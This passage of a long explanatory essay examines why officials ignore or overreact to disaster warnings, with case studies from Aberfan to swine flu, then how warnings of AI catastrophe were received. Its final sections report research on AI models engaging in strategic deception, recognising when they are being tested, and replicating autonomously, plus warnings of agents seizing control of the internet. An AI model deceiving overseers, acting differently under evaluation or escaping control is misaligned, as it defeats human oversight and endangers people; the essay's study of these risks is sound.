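Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. Counties that had received 1% more of it over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Nationally, 1% more spending cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in that cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. After accounting for the damage prevented in later cycles, the wearing out of the works, and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar of preparedness spending at about $15.

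This figure is much less certain than it looks on its own. The margin of error on the 0.105% implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. But they counted only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would add to the benefit. Even at $3, the government was probably spending too little.

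"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) calls voters myopic, but not because they forget quickly. Relief spending in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spending over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is collective, which may be part of the reason it wins no votes.

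The main challenge to this reading comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Because people can state a preference in a survey without having to act on it, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them at general elections. This is an approval rate of 82%, compared with 75% for measures put forward by legislatures in general, but with only 11 cases the difference amounts to about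 one measure.

Both findings can be true, because a voter may want prevention but never learn who paid for it. People who read the survey or the ballot paper knew exactly what they were judging. Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they had no data on news coverage, and even a large levee may get very little. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

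Whether voters dislike prevention or just don't notice it makes little difference to a minister deciding this year, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because publicity could help only if voters don't notice. Visible precautions can even attract too much money. Healy and Malhotra think the government may have spent excessively on airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example. Unequal blame therefore predicts neglect only of precautions that nobody sees.

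### How a danger comes to seem normal

The officials described so far knew about the danger. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied organisations that had the information but did not recognise what it meant. He analysed 84 official accident reports published over eleven years and found that disasters usually followed a long "incubation period" in which errors and warning signs built up unnoticed. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) summarises the reasons Turner gave. People held mistaken assumptions, or could not piece together information scattered across a complicated situation. They missed breaches of safety rules because the rules were unclear, and they were reluctant to fear the worst.

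The disaster at Aberfan, a Welsh mining village, fits this description closely. On 21 October 1966 a tip, or heap of colliery waste, slid down a mountain onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children, according to the University of Oxford. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) lists what the National Coal Board could have known. The tip stood on springs that were marked on the official map. Tips there had slid in 1944 and 1963. The local council had complained about "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". But the board had no policy on tips, and neither of its two responsible engineers in the area, who were feuding, inspected this one. Under the law at the time, an accident at a tip had to be reported only if it killed colliery workers.

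Nobody at the board had to weigh the children's lives against the cost of moving the heap, because nobody had the job of asking whether it was safe. Turner did not think such gaps in responsibility arose purely by chance. In passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he observed that powerful organisations can decide which hazards to recognise and can overrule people who see the situation differently. A small council was in a weak position to argue with a nationalised industry.

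The same retrospective quotes Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, who objected that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed. Turner's method has this weakness. As with the 999 lucky towns, feuding engineers and unanswered complaints may be just as common where no disaster follows, so his reports can't show how much these problems raise the chance of a disaster.

Organisations can also set warnings aside in a more orderly way, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. The designers had expected no damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but after a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They calculated how much erosion a ring could stand, concluded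 that there was a margin of safety, and allowed flights to continue. When later shuttles came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the managers had followed the agency's procedures, and that each decision seemed reasonable in the light of the one before. In her view, they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

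Some of the engineers did object. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes how Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, the company responsible for the boosters, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before the launch. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol first recommended a delay. One NASA official replied that he was appalled, and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

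That night looks more like pressure from a customer than like the gradual acceptance Vaughan describes, but the earlier flights help explain why the pressure worked. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, even though seals were damaged on several of them. Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still about a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) that 24 flights in a row would go well, so the record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

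### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Engineers can recognise a danger that their managers never hear about clearly. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during its launch. According to Choo, three groups of staff and contractors separately asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and mission managers turned them all down. The managers refused because the requests had not come through the proper channels, they did not think foam could seriously damage the shuttle, and they worried about delaying the mission. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home.

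The second reason was circular because the managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, and the engineers wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Better images might not have saved the crew, but refusing them meant nobody could find out whether a rescue or repair was worth attempting.

A hierarchy can lose warnings even when nobody in it behaves badly. If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each independently passes on 70% of the warnings they receive, only about 24% will reach the top. Those that do may have lost their detail, as TEPCO's tsunami calculation had by the time the company's president heard of it. A manager may also look foolish for forwarding a warning that turns out to be wrong, but will usually never hear again about one they held back.

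Yet organisations need to filter information. Turner also found cases in which the relevant information arrived but was buried in a mass of irrelevant material. A director who heard all of the engineers' worries would miss the important ones among the rest.

Leaders sometimes receive a warning and do not act on it. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings, a London bank, reported that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was running both the trading desk and the office that was supposed to check it. Choo notes that the report went to several of the bank's most senior people, including a chief executive and the finance director. By February 1995 they had still not separated the two jobs, and Leeson's unauthorised trades had lost about $1 billion and bankrupted the bank. A better reporting line would have made no difference, because the executives already had the warning. They had seen Leeson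 as a star who would bring them profits in a growing market.

### What officials ask about a warning

Political scientists who study war have looked more closely at what happens once a warning arrives. Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion. On their account, officials want to know whether it is true, but also whether it fits existing government policy, includes something they could do, and comes from someone they know.

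These are sensible questions for a busy person. Without a proposed action, the official has no *C* to put into the cost-loss rule. A familiar source has a record that helps the official judge how much to believe, which is useful because, as Woocher argues, analysts who spend their days imagining coups and massacres in detail are likely to overestimate how probable they are. But none of the three questions is about the size of the risk. For a warning of something unprecedented, the answer to all of them will often be "no", since governments rarely have a policy on it or a ready response, and the people who study it tend to be strangers to officials.

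Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, heard similar things in interviews with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. One, a specialist in health security, said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what that means and what return it will bring, and there is no standard answer. Another said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to terms they already use. A third had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which secured a significant sum for research on the ethics of one such risk. The member, he said, did not really care about the issue. The interviewees were few and found largely through personal contacts, so we can't tell how common any of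 this is, but the last case shows that a small, feasible request made through a known contact can secure funding even if the politician doesn't believe in the danger.

Practical recommendations and a willing audience do not always lead to action. In 2015 the consultant Roger Dennis and his team warned New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could cut their supply chains. Two large companies had agreed that the threat was real and commissioned the study, which recommended some low-cost preparations. Day and Dennis write that neither the government nor the private sector made any noticeable changes. In hindsight, they think the report was too dense and should have come with a video and a meeting of influential people. That may be so, but a video would not have changed the other problem they describe, which is that leaders have little incentive to prepare when the timing of a threat is uncertain.

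### Attention as a scarce resource

One of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, with no time to think beyond the next thing. The economists Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2015) model this idea formally in *Inattention to rare events*. They assume that the information needed to respond well to every situation is available, but nobody has the capacity to absorb it all. A rational person therefore gives more thought to situations that are more likely to arise.

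Suppose a team has ten days to plan for two emergencies. One is certain to happen this year, and the other has a 1% chance. Either would cause a loss of 1,000 if the team had no plan, and each day spent planning for an emergency halves the remaining loss from it. The team minimises its average loss by spending about 8.3 days on the common emergency and 1.7 on the rare one, which reduces the losses to about 3 and 312. The rare emergency is a hundred times less likely but now does a hundred times more damage, so the average loss from each is the same and the team would gain nothing by moving time from one to the other. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt derive the same relationship in general. If the team had only six days, it should spend all of them on the common emergency and have no plan for the rare one.

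This is a good defence of officials who neglect rare emergencies only when those emergencies are minor. If the rare emergency would cause a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the best plan is to spend five days on each. Neglect becomes attractive to the team again if other people bear most of the loss. Suppose that, in the original example, the team never bears more than 200 of the loss from any emergency, as when a company goes bankrupt and leaves its victims with the rest. The team would then do best for itself by spending all ten days on the common emergency. This lowers its own average loss, but raises the average loss to everyone from about 6 to about 11.

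Maćkowiak and Wiederholt use the model to explain what happened at Fukushima after the tsunami. Workers needed to release pressure from a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. Working this out in advance would have taken almost no effort. When American officials and bankers met in September 2008 to save the bank Lehman Brothers, they spent nearly the whole weekend planning its sale and little time on what to do if no sale was possible. Both cases fit the model, but the economists chose them because they had ended badly. The model explains the missing instructions better than it explains TEPCO's failure to protect the plant, because the company's managers had paid attention to the tsunami estimate and then sent it for more study.

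### Which explanations fit the cases?

If optimism or lack of experience were the whole problem, officials would sincerely think the risk was small, even when they had nothing to lose by taking precautions. The explanations in this section lead to different predictions, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism and lack of experience | Officials underestimate the risk even in private | Base rates and training in probability |
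| Unequal blame | Officials accept the estimate but put off acting | Publicity for preparation, or a penalty for delay |
| Gradual acceptance | Insiders worry less than newcomers do | Limits fixed in advance, and outside reviewers |
| Filtering | Junior staff know more than leaders do | A direct route to the top |
| Persuasion | Equally good warnings fare differently depending on the sender and the proposal | A feasible request, made through a trusted contact |
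| Inattention | Nobody rejected a plan, but none exists | Someone whose job is to think about rare events |

Psychology does not clearly predict that officials will refuse to pay for protection. Woocher expects them to resist prevention because people would rather risk a large loss later than accept a certain one now. But most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment preferred a small certain loss to a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large one. If ministers did the same with public money, they would buy too much protection against rare disasters. Unequal blame better explains why they often buy too little, since the minister at the start of this section accepted the experts' figure but still declined the wall.

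Unequal blame also explains the behaviour of the Dutch authorities before 1953 better than optimism does. They knew how bad the dikes were, and other work brought quicker results. Filtering can't be the main explanation for Britain in February 2020, because all four governments had the 80% figure. Their trust in the existing plans was probably closer to optimism, though ministers also had misleading assurances from their subordinates. The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate, because someone who gains by ignoring a risk may come to believe that it is small. Asking officials for anonymous estimates could help tell them apart. If those estimates were much higher than the official ones, training officials in probability would not help much.

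Several of these causes may operate at once, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If a government punished everyone who failed to act on a warning, managers would have good reason to forward every warning they received, but leaders would have no more time to read them.

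## When is it right to set a worst case aside?

Leaders who receive more warnings than they have time to read must set most of them aside. They are often right to do so, because many of the threats never happen, and precautions cost money and sometimes cause deaths.

### The case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (May 2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They count the risks of a proposal but ignore its benefits, and they expect its supporters to prove that the worst case is impossible. This kind of reasoning can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. The reasoning also rewards ignorance, because people focus on what they can imagine instead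 of what they know.

According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain (Evans, 2012, *Nightmare Scenario*). Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 justifies spending up to $10 to prevent the loss, but treating the loss as certain would justify spending up to $1,000.

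Precautions can also do harm. For about three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities did not start building any new nuclear plants, although they finished many already under construction. Evans thinks the coal and oil plants they built instead did far more damage than the accident. He probably blames fear too much for the halt, since utilities were already cancelling reactors because of their cost before the accident, but he is right to count the harm from coal and oil.

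Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, objects to the strongest form of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should avoid any step that might cause harm until someone has shown it to be safe. He argues that regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle in this form forbids the steps it requires. He accepts weaker versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

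These are good objections to treating the worst case as certain, but they don't rule out describing it, because nobody can estimate the size of a loss without some idea of how it would happen. Schneier's essay appeared while oil from a blown-out well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, and one reader replied that the industry had dismissed "a scenario that was perhaps inevitable" as unthinkable. Another objected that nobody can calculate the probabilities Schneier wants when an event is unique, and that inventing a figure is worse than admitting ignorance.

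### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

Christoph Meyer, the political scientist who studied conflict warnings with De Franco and Otto, thinks researchers have paid too little attention to overreaction, which can do as much harm as ignoring a threat. If governments learn only from the threats they missed, they will ask for more warnings and act on them sooner. Meyer expects this to lead to harmful overreactions and eventually to paralysis, when there are more warnings than anyone can act on. One of his examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose planners assumed the worst about leaving Saddam Hussein in power and the best about what would follow his removal.

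Van Veen, Smith and the TEPCO engineers are well known because the flooding they warned about happened. As with the 999 lucky towns, few people look into a warning about a dike that held. A collection of ignored warnings that came true also leaves out the warnings officials heeded, whether acting on them prevented a disaster or wasted a lot of money. Such a collection can show how institutions set warnings aside, but not how often they are wrong to do so.

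Such a collection can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 1% of 10,000 possible threats are real, and that a skilled warner catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other threats | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All threats | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true. An official who dismisses every alarm will be right about 85% of the time and may come to think the warner is a crank. But a historian who studies only the 100 disasters will find that the warner predicted 90 of them, and may conclude that the official was foolish to dismiss the warnings.

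Whether the official should act depends on the cost of protection. Suppose each real threat would cause a loss of 1,000 and protection always prevents it. Acting on every alarm then prevents losses of 90,000. If protection costs 2 each time, responding to all 585 alarms costs 1,170, which is well worth it even though 495 of the responses are wasted. If it costs 200, the total is 117,000, and the official should ignore the alarms. A mayor could therefore reasonably refuse to evacuate a town after one such alarm, but would be foolish not to send someone to inspect the dike.

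### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that one soldier died and 12 others were hospitalized. The virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans, and most people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Many researchers also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968.

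The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a history of the affair for the American health secretary, report in *Sencer Decides* that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a figure at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered.

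David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, then treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks to secure enough eggs to grow the virus, but the decision to start injecting people could have waited. Sencer argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress approved a $137 million programme to vaccinate the whole population of 213 million.

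Buying the vaccine is easy to defend. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and the vaccine could have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, the programme would have saved 2,500 lives on average, at about $55,000 per life. Even if the chance was 2%, it would have saved 500 on average, at about $274,000 per life.

The case for injecting people weakened as the months passed. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that by early April there was no evidence of further spread anywhere in the world. A panel of 15 experts consulted that spring put the chance of further outbreaks at 10%. The programme still went ahead and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

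The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme on 16 December after finding cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse, among vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* estimates about ten excess cases per million vaccinations, which comes to about 450 in all. The disease kills 3% to 10% of patients, so perhaps 14 to 45 of these people died.

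At that rate, vaccinating all 213 million people would have caused about 2,100 cases and between 64 and 213 deaths. Under the earlier assumptions about a pandemic, the vaccine would have caused more deaths than it prevented on average if the chance of a pandemic had fallen below a threshold between 0.3% and 0.9%. Nobody could have calculated this in March, because nobody knew about the side effect. But officials could have made injecting people a separate decision and reviewed it as evidence came in.

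Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, while infection caused illness within days, and air travel could spread the disease across the country. The programme's pace supports their argument, since vaccinating everybody at 4.5 million people a week would have taken 47 weeks. But people would probably have come forward faster during a visible outbreak, and some sceptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That rule would have avoided the injections of 1976, but in a real pandemic two months might have been too slow for many cities.

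In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin immunisation deserves "serious question and debate", but maintain that when people could die, it is better to do too much than too little. This is often true when the precaution is cheap and harmless, but less so when it means injecting 213 million people. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer over the decision in February 1977, which shows that officials can lose their jobs for acting on a false alarm as well as for missing a real threat.

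### Were the year 2000 repairs needed?

Most of the world did not vaccinate against swine flu in 1976 and had no pandemic either, so the alarm was almost certainly false. The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems, about $100 billion of it in the United States, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

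Defenders of the repairs argue that little went wrong because programmers had done their work. They had found real faults in testing, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A laboratory in Sheffield, for example, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because its computer miscalculated their ages.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that some countries, and many small businesses, spent little on the Y2K bug and had few problems. This is better evidence of a false alarm than the quiet New Year, which would also have followed a successful repair. But the countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and they could use corrected software that others had paid to develop.

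Both sides may be partly right. A bank or a power company could not safely wait to see what broke, but an office that found its invoices dated 1900 could correct them in January. Much of the spending on minor systems was probably unnecessary, even if repairs to critical ones prevented serious harm.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some losses may be so large that they dominate the calculation even when they are very unlikely. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this could be true of climate change. His argument depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. In the table, each loss is ten times as large as the one before. With a thin tail, it is a hundred times less likely, but with a fat tail it is only five times less likely.

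| Loss | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: average loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

With the thin tail, an analyst can ignore every row after the first and still count 90% of the average loss. With the fat tail, each row adds twice as much as the one above, so the total would grow without limit if the table continued in the same way. An analyst who stopped at a loss of 10 would miss four-fifths of the total in these four rows.

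Weitzman thought that climate risks had a fat tail because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming. In the formula he used, the harm to welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, even though money losses cannot exceed everything people own. Combining the fat tail with this formula, he found that a society should be willing to pay almost anything now to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. He saw this result as a sign that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the extremes, and did not take it literally.

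William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of the costs of climate change, replied that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm is unlimited. He found unlimited harm implausible, because societies live with small chances of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, without spending everything to remove them. Governments can also learn and change course. In his own model, catastrophe required a strong climate response to emissions, severe damage and a failure of policy all at once.

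Nordhaus's objection refutes the claim that we should pay almost anything, but putting a limit on the harm does not settle how much to pay. The average loss is 1.5 if the fat-tailed table stops at a loss of 1,000, but 12.7 if it stops at a million. Weitzman replied that nobody knows where to set the limit, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the analysis.

Critics also object that people could justify any demand by invoking an enormous loss. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile on average. The mugger could also threaten a large enough loss to the same effect. But Pascal has only the mugger's word that paying makes the reward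 more likely, so he has no reason to pay.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses a rule for cases where nobody can give probabilities: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who would apply such a rule only to realistic threats. Even then, each precaution could look justified by itself although nobody could afford them all, and a society that paid to remove every possible catastrophe might have nothing left for harms with a 90% chance of happening.

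Ignoring risks below a minimum probability would exclude Pascal's mugger, but planners have to apply that minimum to a whole class of events, because a hundred separate ways for a dam to fail, each with a 0.01% chance, add up to about a 1% chance of failure. The objection about muggers applies when the size of the loss is the only reason to take a claim seriously. It is irrelevant to a well-supported risk of 1%, which planners can weigh with ordinary arithmetic.

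### Four tests

*Is there a causal path?* Someone should be able to describe each step and give evidence that it could happen. Even a convincing path may be improbable. If it has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the probability of the whole path is about 3%. Many expensive precautions wouldn't be justified at that probability, but it shouldn't be ignored if the loss would be enormous. In 1976 there was good evidence that the swine flu virus could spread between people, but the theory that pandemics come at regular intervals was weak. Dowdle points out that the accepted pandemics since 1890 had come 28, 39 and 11 years apart.

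*Is the evidence independent?* In the example of the 10,000 threats, one alarm means a 15% chance that the threat is real. If a second warner of equal skill, working from separate evidence, also raises the alarm, the chance rises to about 77%, but it stays at 15% if the second warner is only repeating the first. Ten experts who rely on the same theory may provide little more evidence than one. Neustadt and Fineberg noticed this problem among influenza specialists and wanted scientists from outside the field to check the specialists' reasoning.

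Officials who reject the full precaution should check whether a cheaper measure would remove part of the risk before they drop the scenario. In 1976, US officials could have made the swine flu vaccine and stored it. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors while it waited for its study. If even the cheapest useful measure costs more than the risk justifies, officials can set the scenario aside until the evidence changes.

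Whether to set a worst case aside depends partly on what could be undone. A government can throw away vaccine it hasn't used, but injections are irreversible. A meltdown is irreversible too, which is a reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Although he has objections to precaution, he thinks strong protection is reasonable when the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

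These judgments can change, so anyone who sets a worst case aside should be able to name the evidence that would make them reconsider it, and officials should record that evidence. Alexander wanted a similar test for the vaccine, asking what evidence would justify holding it back.

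## How have warnings of AI catastrophe been received?

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, forecast that machines would one day take control away from people. Within ten years the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Veiga (2026) recalls both predictions in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. For decades governments could reasonably ignore these warnings because no machine was close to having the necessary abilities, and governments began to respond only in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

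### From one sentence to a vetoed bill

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement described no scenario and proposed no remedy, so politicians could endorse it without committing to a policy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words within four months. By comparison, nearly a year passed before TEPCO's president heard even a vague version of the tsunami estimate. In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where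 world leaders commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Others disputed the warnings. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, which Price criticises at length, dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for discussion of actual risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated, but accepted that it could not rule out a catastrophe and that nobody had early-warning indicators for one.

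In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general, and be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

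Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI bill, without denying the danger. California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* quotes him as writing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acts. His main objection, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*, he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and insisted that regulation rest on empirical evidence. The blogger Zvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and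 follow it.

The objection about size has held up fairly well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may undermine rules based on the computing power used to train it. But this is a reason to choose a better threshold, since vetoing a bill because it covers too few dangerous models leaves all of them uncovered. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

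### The warnings of September 2026

The federal government relied mostly on voluntary measures. Under a White House scheme, companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department abruptly forced Anthropic to take two models offline, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). One returned later that month in a limited form, with added safeguards.

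In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, put the chance above 10%. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that Altman acknowledged AI could go "very badly".

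These warnings were more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023, but the response was mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders called on his colleagues to meet and discuss the danger. The day after Amodei's warning, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. Congress was considering several bills, including one that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but AI companies still faced no mandatory national rules. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had said in July that AI must not evade human control.

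Warnings about AI have reached people in power more easily than the 1946 report on the Dutch dikes, which stayed secret, or TEPCO's tsunami estimate, which the regulator received only four days before the tsunami. But leaders disagree about whether to believe the AI warnings, and those who do believe them disagree about what to do.

### What can the past tell us?

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to earlier panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine. In the early 1970s, writers said the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion.

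This record is a reason to lower one's estimate, but if 19 in 20 such warnings were false, the remaining 5% would still justify a good deal of cheap protection. Lewis also chose his entries to show that nothing happened, so his list is biased in the opposite direction from a list of ignored warnings that came true. One entry is doubtful. He contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people with the 7 million killed by Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was closer than he allows. Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons posed an existential threat, although nuclear war never came. And a warning of human extinction could never be recorded as correct, because nobody would be left to record it.

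A simpler objection is that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. The 74 quiet years on the Ahr were weak evidence of safety, and the record for AI is weaker still, because systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves have existed for only a few years. But the lack of a precedent is a real problem for those giving the warnings. Wemelsfelder had 17,500 high waters to draw on, the Japanese assessment had three great earthquakes, and British officials had SARS and MERS. AI has produced no events on that scale for a sceptic to examine and argue about, so a sceptic can fairly ask for some other kind of evidence.

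### Is there a mechanism, or only science fiction?

Joe Buccino, a retired American army colonel, complained in RealClearWorld in February 2026 that the warnings lack specificity. Nuclear weapons destroy cities and pandemics spread from person to person, but resignation letters and viral essays about AI rarely explain how it would cause damage. Officials with few staff then have to separate the technical concerns from the science fiction.

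He is right about the 2023 statement and many of the letters, but the research literature is more specific. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and works in a setting that gives it the opportunity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a longer chain, in which a hazardous process has effects in the real world, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it and causes a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. The paper stresses that each step needs its own evidence, and that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and can adapt.

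The evidence for the early steps is uneven. Uuk and colleagues found the most support for strategic deception, with seven assessments of studies, although they could not tell whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern under artificial prompts. They called autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". But Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two groups may disagree partly about what to measure, since a model could recognise an artificial test without knowing much about itself.

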